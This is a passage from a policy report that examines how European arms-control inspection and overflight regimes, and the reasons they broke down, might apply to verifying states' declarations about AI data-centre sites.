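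Owners have good reason to camouflage their sites, because attack drones may use cameras to find targets. One possible rule would let owners hide details that a declaration may omit, but not anything it must include. They could then put netting over a declared missile launcher to hide its exact position, because they have to declare only whether the site has such weapons. They could not disguise an undeclared launcher as a storage shed. A rival could still mistake permitted netting for a violation, so it would sometimes have to ask what was underneath.

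The rule should also make clear that hacking does not count as national technical means. Otherwise a rival could describe a break-in to a site's computers as verification and complain when the owner blocked it.

### The complaint that Russia was mapping infrastructure

Owners of AI sites would worry that flights meant to reassure a rival would also help it choose targets. Senior American officers made this complaint about Open Skies. The Stimson Center reports that Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of US Strategic Command, said the treaty had become a critical part of Russian intelligence collection against the United States. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that the flights gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence on critical infrastructure, bases, ports, all of our facilities".

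The two officers were mainly concerned about a new Russian digital camera that recorded colour and near-infrared light, and about what computers could extract from its pictures. In the remarks that the Stimson Center quotes, neither officer identified a particular flight or facility, and both relied on their professional judgement of what the camera could do. Other American officials had similar suspicions, and Spitzer reports that the United States took eight months to sign the camera's certification.

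The Stimson Center replied that the camera was commercially available and subject to the same 30 cm resolution limit as film, while sharper satellite images were already on sale. The treaty let the United States fit a digital camera too. Washington decided to do so in 2012, but the Pentagon did not ask for bids until 2015, even though the cost was only about $45 million. American aircraft made twice as many flights over Russia in 2015 as Russian aircraft made over the United States.

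The reply is convincing on single photographs, but it doesn't show that the flights were useless for mapping. Dunay and colleagues list transport infrastructure and industry among the things analysts can assess. The treaty allows states to use the pictures only for its own purposes, but once an intelligence agency has a copy, nobody can check how the agency uses it. Spitzer accepts that analysts can learn more with colour and digital processing, and notes that all parties can benefit.

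For AI sites, ordinary photographs at 30 cm would add little to this danger. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst identified the substations at Colossus from satellite images, and an attacker could do the same. Thermal images are a greater concern because a transformer in use is warmer than an idle spare, so an image sharp enough to distinguish individual transformers could show a saboteur which ones the site depends on. Negotiators could limit thermal images of AI sites to a resolution of 3.5 metres, which HotSat-2 already offers. Analysts could probably still see whether a large cooling plant was running, but would find it much harder to pick out individual transformers.

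## On-site inspections

A rival has to send inspectors to learn how much floor space a finished underground hall has or which cables run into it, because overhead photographs can't show either. The CFE Treaty has detailed rules for such visits, including which doors inspectors may open and what the host may cover. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection* reproduces these rules in full.

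### How a CFE inspection runs

The treaty's unit for inspection is the "object of verification", usually a brigade, regiment or air wing that holds equipment limited by the treaty at its declared location. Storage depots, repair units, training establishments and military airfields can also count. Several objects may share one declared site. If two brigades occupy the same barracks, inspectors who choose one of them may search the whole site except the areas that belong only to the other.

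Under the CFE Treaty, each state must accept a yearly number of inspections equal to 15% of its objects of verification, known as its passive quota. The quota was 20% for the treaty's first 120 days, when nobody had yet checked the original declarations. No state has to accept more than half of its yearly quota from a single inspecting state. At 15%, a country with 40 AI sites would have to accept six inspections a year.

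The inspecting state must give at least 36 hours' notice before its team reaches the country. The notice includes the airport or border crossing but not the site, which the team reveals between one and 16 hours after arriving. The host then has to get the team there within nine hours, or 15 if the terrain is difficult. It cannot refuse to open a declared site, and it may delay the visit only because of events beyond its control or because too many teams are already at work.

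A host state has at least a day and a half to prepare every base in the country, but usually no more than nine hours to prepare the one the inspectors have chosen. It can sometimes guess their choice in advance, because states link each declared site to particular points of entry.

A team has up to nine inspectors and can split into three groups. On arrival, the host gives them a diagram showing the site's boundary, entrances, roads and main buildings. The host must also explain any difference between the equipment present and the figures it last declared. If tanks are missing, for example, it has to say where they are. If more than 15% of them are away, the team may go there next.

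Inspectors may bring binoculars, tape measures, torches, compasses, cameras and laptops, but they need the host's approval for anything else. They may examine equipment only closely enough to count it and identify its type. They can photograph the equipment they find, but they need the escorts' consent to photograph sensitive points or the inside of most buildings. The team can stay for up to 48 hours. Before leaving, it hands over a written report, and the escorts have an hour to add comments and countersign it.

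### Covered equipment and narrow doors

The host may shroud individual equipment and keep inspectors out of sensitive points, meaning any equipment, structure or location that it designates as sensitive. Under the protocol, the host should keep sensitive points as few and as small as possible. In return, the escorts must state whether the covered object or closed place contains any of the weapons or look-alikes that inspectors came to count. If it does, they must give the number and type, and satisfy the inspectors that there are no more.

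If the escorts say that a covered object contains no treaty-limited equipment, the protocol does not specify any further proof. This matters little for tanks, which are recognizable under a sheet, but a covered server cabinet could hold almost anything that fits inside.

The protocol also limits which rooms inspectors may enter. They have a right to enter any place where the listed equipment is permanently or routinely present. Elsewhere, escorts can keep them out of a structure, or an area within it, if the only ways in are personnel doors no more than two metres wide. Escorts can also refuse to open a container if any of its dimensions is under two metres.

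Modern battle tanks are about 3.5 metres wide, so nobody can hide one behind a two-metre door. Inspectors can therefore rule out tanks without looking inside, and the host can keep its offices, code rooms and command posts private. The rule was not perfect, because the treaty counted heavy mortars as artillery and a crew can wheel one through such a door.

At an AI site, the two-metre rule would still work for missile launchers mounted on lorries, but it would be useless for computers. A typical server rack is about 60 cm wide, and some current racks hold 72 of the most advanced chips. Escorts could refuse to open such a rack because it is less than two metres wide, and they could also keep inspectors out of almost every room. The rule would work even less well for cables, since an optical fibre needs only a hole in the wall.

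Electrical power is the closest substitute for size. Under a rule invented for this report, the host could keep a room closed if its power supply could not deliver more than 100 kilowatts. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, such a room could run at most 66 chips, far too few to train a leading model. But inspectors would have to examine circuit breakers and trace power cables, which would reveal the layout of the power supply. The rule also would not cover storage or network links, which use very little power.

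### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets a state search a place where nobody has declared anything. The inspecting state draws a boundary around an area of up to 65 square kilometres, with no two points more than 16 kilometres apart. The distance limit prevents it from choosing a long, thin strip along a railway or border. Inspectors may name particular buildings they want to see, and they have up to 24 hours in the area.

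The host has two hours to answer and may refuse. If it refuses, it must provide "all reasonable assurance" that the area contains no equipment limited by the treaty. The refusal does not count against the quota, and the team can immediately name another area or a declared site. A state that keeps refusing will look guilty, but one refusal may just mean that the area includes an intelligence headquarters.

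After the CFE Treaty's early phases, a state had to accept challenge inspections numbering up to 23% of the declared-site inspections due on its territory, with a minimum of one. These counted towards the same total. For a country with 40 AI sites and six visits a year, 23% comes to 1.4, so only one of the six could be a challenge inspection. This ratio made sense for armies that kept most of their tanks at known bases. It would be less suitable for AI sites if the greatest fear is an undeclared data centre.

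### The Vienna Document's lighter visits

Under the Vienna Document, inspectors visit an area to check whether the military activity there matches what the state has announced, and evaluation visitors check a unit's declared personnel and major weapons at its normal location. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, a state need not accept more than three inspections a year.

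| | CFE declared site | CFE challenge | Vienna inspection | Vienna evaluation visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Equipment at a declared unit | Equipment anywhere in an area | Military activity in an area | A declared unit |
| Least notice | 36 hours | 36 hours | 36 hours | 5 days |
| May the host refuse? | No | Yes | Not within the quota | Not within the quota |
| Yearly limit | 15% of objects | 23% of declared-site visits | 3 | 1 per 60 units, at most 15 |

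Vienna inspection teams have up to four members. They may survey the area, but they have no general right to enter military installations, vehicles or aircraft. This access is enough for the purpose because a division on exercise is easy to see from a road. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2020), which supports American bases during such inspections, describes a three-day inspection between the United States and Russia in northern Germany in August 2020, the first in the European theatre since the pandemic began.

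The Vienna Document's evaluation visit is a better model for an AI site than its area inspection, because it checks a particular place against a written declaration. But the five days' notice it requires is long enough to move a missile battery and remove the traces. A scheme for AI sites would do better to combine the evaluation visit's purpose with the CFE Treaty's shorter notice and rights of entry.

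### A visit to an imaginary AI site

Suppose nine inspectors visit the imaginary site whose yearly form appeared earlier. Its owner has declared between 5,000 and 10,000 square metres of underground floor space, defences against drones but not against aircraft or missiles, and a training network cut off from the internet. The team follows CFE rules adapted to these claims and splits into three groups.

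The first group walks the perimeter and can confirm that the fence is in the location given on the form and that the site has an anti-drone gun. One gun is enough to confirm the "yes" on the form, so the host could show a single gun and cover its control screen. Confirming that there are no long-range missiles takes much more work, because the group has to look into every shed with a door wide enough for a launcher. In doing so, it will probably notice how many anti-drone guns there are and where they stand, details deliberately left off the form.

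Inspectors who find no launcher learn only that none is there that day. Concrete launch pads, a radar mast or a missile store would be harder to remove, and the inspectors would have good reason to ask about them.

The second group measures the underground hall with a tape measure. The host has covered the server racks with curtains and brought the inspectors in by an indirect route, so that they can't easily tell where the hall's entrances and power supply are. Satellite images taken before the roof was built showed a concrete floor of 110 metres by 100, or 11,000 square metres. The inspectors measure 90 metres by 100, or 9,000 square metres, which matches the form but is 2,000 square metres less than the satellite figure.

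The host says the missing 20 metres are a solid blast barrier. A hidden room in that space could hold 20 megawatts of computers, or about 13,000 chips, at the density assumed earlier. Inspectors inside a finished hall can't tell which it is without drilling through the wall or using radar, and radar would need the host's approval. The host's explanation goes into the report regardless, and later evidence might contradict it.

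The third group checks the network. The escorts take the group to the room where outside lines enter the building and show that none of them connects to the training cluster. The inspectors can trace visible cables and put numbered seals on unused sockets, so next year's team can see whether anyone has opened them. They cannot rule out another fibre behind a panel, a radio link on the roof, or a new cable connected after they leave.

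Even with every curtain removed, the inspectors could not tell what the cluster trains, where copies of the model weights are, or why the owner buried the hall.

### The odds of catching a false declaration

Inspectors can visit only some of a country's sites each year. If a country has N sites, m of them have false declarations and inspectors choose k at random, the chance that they visit at least one of the false ones is

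1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all k inspected sites were declared truthfully. With 40 sites and six inspections, the formula gives a 15% chance of inspecting at least one falsely declared site if there is one, and about 39% if there are three.

More inspections help, but the number needed rises quickly. Inspectors would need 21 visits a year to have a 90% chance of visiting at least one of three false sites. If there were only one false site, they would need 36 visits, enough to cover nearly every site.

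Inspectors are also more likely to find a breach if it lasts for several years. If they make six new random choices each year, the chance of visiting a single false site at least once in five years is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. This helps against a permanent structure such as an undeclared hall, but not against a missile battery that is there for a month. Five years may also be too long to wait if the fear is of a breakout.

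Inspectors may also visit a false site and miss the breach. If they notice it only half the time, the yearly chance of catching at least one of three false sites falls from 39% to 21%. For a claim such as network isolation, they would probably notice a breach less than half the time.

Inspectors seldom have to choose sites at random, however. Suppose one declaration is false, and satellite images and other intelligence point to ten suspicious sites, with an 80% chance that the falsely declared site is among them. Inspectors who visited six of the ten would have a 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% chance of finding it, more than three times their chance in a random search.

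Choosing sites in this way has two drawbacks. It shows the host which sites have attracted suspicion, and a careful host might work out how. A builder who knows what arouses suspicion can also put the false declaration at an unremarkable site, where inspectors who rely entirely on the list will never go. Inspectors could reserve two of the six visits for sites chosen at random from the other 30, since no host can learn to avoid random inspections. The overall chance of success would fall to about 33%, but a site off the list would face a 7% risk of a visit instead of none.

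### Proposals for inspecting data centres

The best-developed proposals for checking data centres concern rules about AI itself, such as a requirement to test powerful models before release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways to check such rules: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

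Baker and colleagues list physical inspection as a supplement to the six, along with checks of building design, security cameras and satellite images, because they consider each either too limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. Inspectors looking for an undeclared cluster first need a suspicious place to visit, and they would struggle to find computers that the owner had put underwater or spread over many small sites.

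They rank inspections low because they want to verify rules such as a requirement to test models, and inspectors can't tell by walking through a building whether a company has done that. A declaration of site protection mostly covers walls, floors and weapons, which inspectors can examine directly.

The design check is the most relevant of their supplements. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, verifies a plant's design information partly by visiting during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centres, where a hidden room could house an undeclared cluster. At the imaginary site, a visit before the builders closed the far wall would have shown whether the last 20 metres were solid.

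The check works only if inspectors know about the building in time. It can't cover halls finished before the owner joined the scheme, and a builder could knock through a wall later. Tamper-evident cameras, which Baker and colleagues also suggest, could watch the wall or a sealed network cabinet between visits, and inspectors would check the recordings on site. But the owner would want each camera to point only at one door, since recordings of staff routines would help a saboteur.

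Staff could reveal what inspectors miss. Baker and colleagues propose interviews limited to agreed questions and confidential channels for reporting violations, though they call the reliability of both unclear. Both methods may be better at exposing underground halls than secret software, because building a hall requires excavation crews, electricians and concrete suppliers, and contractors' workers may be less loyal to the project than a small team of engineers. A state that vets and watches its workers closely could still prevent them from talking.

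Baker and colleagues also warn against relying on one strong method. A violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so the scheme is roughly as good as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 90% chance of exposing a lie at a declared site but only a 20% chance of finding an undeclared one, a violator would build an undeclared site. Improving inspections at declared sites would achieve nothing until the search for undeclared ones also improved.

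*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report of the same year by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes using machines to answer questions that visitors can't. This would involve installing simple, single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked. The shared centre would run tests on sensitive material without revealing it to either side. Harack and colleagues think that states making a serious effort could verify rules on AI computing this way within a few years.

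Such hardware might one day show what a training cluster is doing, which inspectors cannot see. But Baker and colleagues warn that a monitoring device could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage, so both sides would have to examine its design and take apart a random sample of the devices. Owners who worry about a visiting inspector with a tape measure will worry far more about a device that stays in the building.

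Harack and colleagues also list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice, which would leave fewer other secrets for visitors to see. They note that in nuclear verification, how often inspectors must visit depends partly on how long a state would need to build a bomb. By the same reasoning, yearly visits could be enough for a buried hall that takes 18 months to build, but an air-defence battery would need unannounced visits or continuous monitoring.

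### Espionage, private owners and managed access

Hosts have reason to fear spying, because inspectors who can confirm a declaration can also learn things that help an attack. The CFE Treaty offers some protection. Each state may propose up to 400 inspectors, and the other states can strike any name from the list. Escorts examine the team's equipment when it enters the country and may impound anything that could do more than the inspection requires.

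But CFE inspectors also have some diplomatic privileges. The host may not arrest them or read their papers, so it can't stop them from leaving with a sketch of the power supply. Publishing their findings requires the inspecting state's consent, but an AI company would want it to require the host's instead.

Most CFE inspections took place on military land, where a government could order its officers to open the gates. A challenge area might also include farms and factories, so Britain passed a law in 1991 that gave inspectors rights of entry. Its schedule, *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), reprints the treaty's rules on shrouding, measurement and photography. Companies own many AI sites, and a company may have secrets to protect from its own government, its competitors and the rival state.

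Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have more experience with private property, because many chemicals that can go into weapons also have ordinary uses. The inspectorate, based in The Hague, has made thousands of visits to commercial plants. For the most sensitive cases, the convention provides for managed access, under which the host negotiates how inspectors can answer their question without learning anything else.

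Under managed access, the host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off instruments that display data. It can limit chemical analysis to whether the chemicals in question are present. It can also ask inspectors to pick rooms at random instead of opening them all. The detection formula then applies to rooms. If a building has 20 rooms and one contains a violation, opening five gives a 25% chance of finding it. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

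These negotiations take time, and in a challenge inspection under the convention, the host can wait up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country before letting it inside the site. During the wait, inspectors may watch the exits and check departing vehicles to stop the host from emptying the building, but they may not search people or private cars. At an AI site, inspectors watching the gates would catch a missile launcher or a lorry full of server racks, but someone could carry out a drive containing model weights in a pocket.

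The convention also takes account of owners' legal rights. The host must allow the greatest possible access, subject to its constitutional duties on property and searches. In the United States, if a plant's owner does not consent, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal search warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection. Owners can also claim compensation from the government if inspectors take their trade secrets.

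A similar law for AI sites would reassure companies, but it could weaken challenge inspections. A court would want evidence before it let foreign inspectors into a building, and that evidence may come from intelligence that the rival will not share. Owners of declared sites could instead consent in advance, perhaps in return for a licence or government help with security.

The chemical convention's record shows that companies can tolerate routine visits. It is much weaker evidence that managed access can resolve a serious accusation against an unwilling host, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The convention's inspectors work for an international organisation, whereas CFE inspectors work for the states that send them, so a Chinese company would find it easier to admit an official from The Hague than an American officer.

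Managed access works best when the question is narrow. Inspectors can check whether a shed contains a missile launcher by looking through the door. They can check whether a hall is smaller than 10,000 square metres by measuring it while the host keeps sensitive equipment covered, and they can report a range instead of the exact figure. Checking whether a network is isolated is harder, because any cabinet the host covers might contain a cable that connects the network to the outside. The owner would have to reveal the network's design to prove the claim, and the rival would still have to take the last few cabinets on trust.

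## Why the European tools eroded

Russia stopped accepting CFE inspections in December 2007 and left the Open Skies Treaty in December 2021. It stopped sending its yearly Vienna Document data after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its annexation of Crimea in 2014 greatly sped up the decline, but the CFE Treaty had already been failing for years. States could copy these tools for AI sites with few changes if one country's wars were the only reason they failed, but a copy would repeat any drafting faults that contributed to the failure.

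### How the CFE Treaty ended

The CFE Treaty balanced the forces of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. By the spring of 1999 the Warsaw Pact was gone, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined NATO, but their tanks still counted towards the eastern total. At a summit in Istanbul that November, the parties signed an adapted treaty. It replaced the alliance totals with a ceiling on each country's own equipment and another on all the equipment in its territory, whoever owned it. Russia also promised there to withdraw its forces from Moldova and Georgia.

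The adapted treaty needed every party's ratification and never took effect. Russia ratified it in 2004, but the NATO members refused to while Russian troops remained in Moldova and Georgia. *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty* (Giveh and Kimball, 2023) reports that Russia rejected this reasoning and complained that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia were under no limits. The four had joined NATO in 2004, and the original treaty had no procedure for admitting them. The adapted treaty did, so NATO's refusal to ratify it prolonged the absence of limits that Russia objected to.

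On 14 July 2007, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation in the CFE Treaty from 12 December. *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* (Hollis, 2007) lists six reasons that Russia gave, including the number of NATO members in the treaty, American deployments in Bulgaria and Romania, the delay in ratifying the adapted treaty, and the Baltic states' absence from the treaty. Russia wanted the adapted treaty in force, or at least applied, by July 2008, and wanted NATO to accept lower limits to make up for its new members. Some observers suspected that the real grievance was an American plan to put missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic.

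The CFE Treaty allows a state to withdraw with 150 days' notice but does not mention suspension. Hollis suggests that Putin may have chosen suspension because Russian law let him suspend a treaty by decree but not end one. Suspension also allowed Russia to return to the treaty later.

NATO (2007) called the decision deeply disappointing and said that 25 of the 30 parties had supported its proposals at an emergency conference the month before. The Arms Control Association reported that when Russia skipped the data exchange that December, the alliance said its members would not respond in kind for the time being. In November 2011 the United States stopped sending Russia data and accepting its inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation* quotes an American official who expected many or all of the allies to do the same. By then, NATO members had been sending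 Russia data for almost four years without receiving any, at a time when few of their governments expected a war with Russia.

Russia still attended the Joint Consultative Group, where the parties discussed disputes, until 11 March 2015. Its delegate, Anton Mazur, told the group that NATO had broken off talks on a new regime in 2011 and that most meetings now consisted of reading out the agenda. TASS (2015), the Russian state news agency, also quotes him as calling attendance too expensive. He asked Belarus to represent Russia in future. Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian diplomat, told Interfax (2015) that the issue had arisen long before the crisis in Ukraine.

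Russia withdrew from the CFE Treaty on 7 November 2023, citing NATO's support for Ukraine and its admission of new members. The NATO allies announced the same day that they would suspend their obligations from 7 December. Sullivan (2023) argued in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* that the allies could not accept limits on their forces while Russia had none and was using its army against another party to the treaty. Giveh and Kimball report that states could continue some measures voluntarily, including data exchanges. The withdrawal changed little in practice, because Russia had not observed the limits since 2007.

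### Open Skies and the disputes over small areas

The Open Skies Treaty placed no limits on forces, and its troubles began with a disputed border. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of the border with a state that is not a party, and Russia applied this rule to both regions. Almost every other government considered them part of Georgia, which was a party. Georgia responded in 2012 by refusing Russian flights over its territory. The dispute later prevented the parties from agreeing on quotas for 2018, and they made almost no flights that year.

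In 2014 Russia limited Open Skies flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It said a Polish crew had zigzagged across the region and disrupted civil air traffic. Kaliningrad is about 200 kilometres from east to west, so a crew could cross it only about twice in one flight. The United States called the limit a violation and later shortened the flights it allowed Russia to make over Hawaii.

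Both sides also turned down particular flights. Turkey refused a Russian route along its border with Syria in February 2016, and Russia stopped an American and Canadian crew from flying over a large military exercise in September 2019. *Under the gun*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, says that states implement both the Open Skies Treaty and the Vienna Document selectively, and that this creates distrust and ambiguity.

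The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it formally withdrew on 22 November. The Trump administration cited the Russian restrictions and repeated the complaint that Russia used the flights to map American infrastructure. Yet Russia had allowed a longer flight over Kaliningrad in February, which suggests that at least one of the disputes was negotiable. Several European governments shared the American concerns about Russia but regretted the withdrawal and stayed in the treaty.

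Russia then asked the remaining parties to promise in writing not to give the United States pictures of Russian territory and to let Russia keep photographing American bases in Europe. It did not get the guarantees it wanted. The Biden administration told Russia in May 2021 that the United States would not rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December. The other 32 parties could still fly over one another, but few worried about the others' armies.

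### Old thresholds in the Vienna Document

OSCE states had committed to reissuing the Vienna Document at least every five years, so the next edition was due in 2016. Richter (2017) describes American support for modernising the document. Western governments wanted lower notification thresholds and more inspections. Russia said it would not negotiate further openness while NATO was trying to contain it, and it could block a new edition because the OSCE takes decisions by consensus. The 2011 edition stayed in force, with its thresholds from 1999.

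Meanwhile, exercises were becoming larger and more frequent. In *The Implications of the State of Conventional Arms Control for European Security*, Richter (2018) writes that each side accused the other of breaking arms-control agreements and increasing the military threat. Russia also relied heavily on the exception for exercises called without warning, a practice it began in 2013, before the Crimea operation.

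The most disputed exercise was Zapad 2017, which Russia and Belarus held from 14 to 20 September. They declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number that would have required them to invite observers from every OSCE state. Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, said that more than 100,000 would take part. Many later Western estimates were lower than hers but still several times the declared figure.

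Under the Vienna Document, states count troops who train under a single command. For Zapad 2017, Western governments also counted air and naval forces, support units, and other Russian exercises held at about the same time. The declaration may therefore have complied with the wording of the rule while leaving out much of what worried the neighbours.

Belarus voluntarily invited observers from seven countries, who could see the part of the exercise on its territory but not most of what Russia was doing elsewhere. In 2021 Russia was more open about the exercise's full size. It said that year's Zapad involved about 200,000 personnel, while Belarus declared 12,800 on its own soil, again just below the threshold for observers.

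In early 2022, Russian forces were assembling around Ukraine, some for a joint exercise in Belarus. *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (Narayan, 2026), a British statement to the OSCE, recounts what followed. On 26 January, Russia gave the organisation's Forum for Security Co-operation a voluntary briefing and said the troops and weapons in the exercise did not exceed the notification threshold. On 2 February, it called warnings of an invasion "hysteria". When worried states used the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activity, Russia stayed away from every meeting the document required, and it invaded on 24 February.

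The voluntary briefing may have been worse than none, because it let Russia repeat a reassurance without having to account for the troops outside the exercise. Western governments learned about those troops mainly from satellites and intelligence.

Zagorski (2024) describes the Vienna Document as not operational during the war. Other states still use parts of it, as Belarus did when it reported its snap exercise of February 2025. Britain also used the forum in 2025 to ask Russia about its incursions into NATO airspace, and was still waiting for answers in February 2026.

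### Russian violations or an unbalanced order

Western governments mostly blame Russia for breaking its commitments. The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the suspension of operation* (2023) describes Russia's CFE withdrawal as the latest in a series of steps that had undermined European security, and says Russia had long failed to comply with the treaty. RMF24's *„Rosja łamie wszystkie dziesięć”. Sikorski ostro o działaniach Moskwy* reports that Polish Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski told the OSCE's ministerial meeting in December 2026 that Europe does not need new rules, and that the existing OSCE principles are enough if Russia keeps to them.

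The events of 2022 support this account, since no change to the Vienna Document would have made a government about to invade its neighbour describe its plans honestly. Western governments could also point out that Russia's troops in Moldova broke a CFE Treaty rule against stationing forces in a country without its consent.

But the account leaves out the allies' part in the treaty's decline. By the end of 2007 Russia had left most of its bases in Georgia, although a dispute remained over one in Abkhazia, and it had well under 2,000 troops in Moldova. NATO delayed limits for a whole continent because of these remaining forces. The allies were defending a principle, and their caution looked wiser after Russia invaded Georgia in 2008. Even so, they chose not to update a treaty that both sides agreed was out of date.

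Russia says NATO upset the balance by expanding. Mazur told the consultative group in 2015 that the allies had got around the CFE limits by admitting new members and had used any pretext to block the adapted treaty. In its 2023 statement, the Russian foreign ministry accused the allies of "openly circumventing" those limits, according to Inquirer's *Russia formally withdraws from key post-Cold War European armed forces treaty*. TASS's *Senior diplomat accuses West, Europe of demonizing Russia, prolonging Ukraine conflict* quotes Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko as calling the war the culmination of a crisis that had been brewing for more than thirty years.

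This explains the events of 2007 better than the Western account. A treaty meant to keep two groups equal could hardly stay fair while states moved from one group to the other. But by then NATO's equipment in Europe was far below the treaty's limits because its members had been cutting their armies, so the imbalance was smaller than it looks from a count of members.

NATO enlargement is a less convincing explanation for the erosion of the other two regimes. The Vienna Document has no alliance limits, and a state that fears a growing alliance has good reason to observe its exercises. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, though, the weaker side has more to fear from what visitors learn, which could make it less willing to be open. But Russia continued to exchange data and accept overflights for years after it suspended the CFE Treaty, so something other than NATO's size must have changed its behaviour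 later.

The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the Russian Federation's Decision to Withdraw* (2023) describes a gradual erosion "mainly since 2007". That date is consistent with both sides' explanations, because each can blame the other for what happened that year.

### Outdated rules and better satellites

Analysts and OSCE officials put more weight on the tools themselves. In *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, Wallner judged in the mid-1990s that the new agreements were already largely ineffective against changed threats, especially ethnic and religious conflicts. OSCE Secretary General Feridun Sinirlioğlu said in June 2026 that negotiators had designed the tools for a different era. He argued that forces are now more mobile and precise, which makes fixed numerical ceilings increasingly obsolete (OSCE, *Opening Remarks by the Secretary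 General*, 2026).

Outdated rules made evasion easy, as the Zapad 2017 exercise showed, but it is less clear that they made states want to evade. The Open Skies parties introduced digital cameras, despite American delays over Russia's camera, and the treaty still lost the United States and Russia, its two most powerful members. In 1999 the CFE parties agreed on a new text for a Europe without the Warsaw Pact, so they had solved much of the technical problem by the time they stopped cooperating.

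The United States had separate reasons for leaving Open Skies. Republican critics in the Senate said that American satellites took better pictures and that the country should not spend money on ageing aircraft. President Trump's administration was also unusually willing to leave arms-control agreements, and it gave notice without waiting the 120 days that Congress had required by law.

The United States already had excellent satellites when it signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, so having them does not explain why it left in 2020, although they meant it lost little by leaving. Its allies, which had fewer satellites, were the most eager to keep the flights. Domestic politics explains the timing better, but only partly, because the next administration also cited Russian violations and did not rejoin.

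The sequence suggests that these causes worked together. Quarrels about matters outside an agreement, such as troops in Moldova or the status of Abkhazia, kept the parties from repairing the agreement or settling their disputes. That left the rules easier to exploit, and each time one side exploited them, the other had a reason to offer less. Russia's wars then turned a slow decline into a collapse. This explanation fits the CFE Treaty best, because the quarrel came eight years before the suspension. It is less convincing for the Vienna Document in 2022, because Russia had decided on war and would probably have ignored a better text too.

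### The arms control that lasted in the Balkans

The Dayton Agreement ended the Bosnian war in 1995. Article IV of one of its annexes required the former enemies to negotiate limits on their heavy weapons, and they signed the resulting agreement in Florence in June 1996. The parties were Bosnia and Herzegovina, its two largely self-governing halves, Croatia, and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro.

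The Florence agreement was a small copy of the CFE Treaty. It limited the same five kinds of weapons and used yearly data exchanges and inspections to check that the parties kept to the limits. The limits for Yugoslavia, Croatia and Bosnia were set in the ratio 5:2:2, so Yugoslavia could keep 1,025 tanks and the other two 410 each. By late 1997 the parties had disposed of more than 6,500 heavy weapons. The OSCE supervised the agreement until the end of 2014, when Bosnia, Croatia, Serbia and Montenegro took over.

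The Florence agreement lasted despite several conditions that supposedly ruined the larger regimes. Croatia joined NATO in 2009 and Montenegro in 2017, while Serbia, which NATO had bombed in 1999, stayed out. Yugoslavia interrupted inspections during the bombing but later resumed them. An alliance can therefore enlarge without ending an arms-control agreement, even when one of the parties distrusts the alliance. Like those planned in the adapted CFE Treaty, the Florence limits applied to countries rather than alliances, so a country could join NATO without upsetting any totals.

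The agreement has also survived its old weapons categories. Serbia has bought Chinese air-defence missiles, which fall outside the agreement's five categories and the CFE Treaty's, but the parties have continued to count tanks and guns. The agreement's survival also weakens Wallner's criticism, since it applied the CFE method to the aftermath of an ethnic war.

There are good reasons not to expect the same success elsewhere. NATO-led troops were in Bosnia from December 1995, foreign officers helped with the inspections, and the governments hoped for Western aid and, in most cases, membership of Western institutions. A party that cheated risked losing that aid and membership, and it couldn't expect to win a war with a few hundred extra tanks. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the gain from cheating was small. The gain from an AI breakout might be enormous, and no outside force could supervise the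 great powers as NATO supervised Bosnia.

The lists of nuclear sites that India and Pakistan exchange have also lasted, but the Florence agreement is the more useful precedent for AI sites because its parties let inspectors in. Nobody knows whether the agreement would survive if one party were preparing an attack, because apparently none has done so since signing it.

### The OSCE debates of 2026

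Sinirlioğlu raised the Vienna Document twice in 2026. In February, he asked the Forum for Security Co-operation to modernise the document and use it more systematically (Sinirlioğlu, 2026, *Secretary General Feridun H. Sinirlioğlu’s Speech*). He also listed AI, quantum computing and biological weapons among capabilities that might prove as destructive as advanced nuclear delivery systems, but did not mention data centres.

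At the OSCE's Annual Security Review Conference on 17 June he offered five ideas. The first was to replace numerical balance with "reasonable sufficiency", under which a state keeps enough forces to deter an attack and is more open about whatever would let it attack quickly. He also suggested replacing broad limits on forces with measures against destabilising behaviour, such as ambiguity and coercion. States would share a current picture of relevant military activity instead of only exchanging fixed data. They would update notification rules to cover risky activities, and inspectors would look at capability, readiness and mobility as well as numbers.

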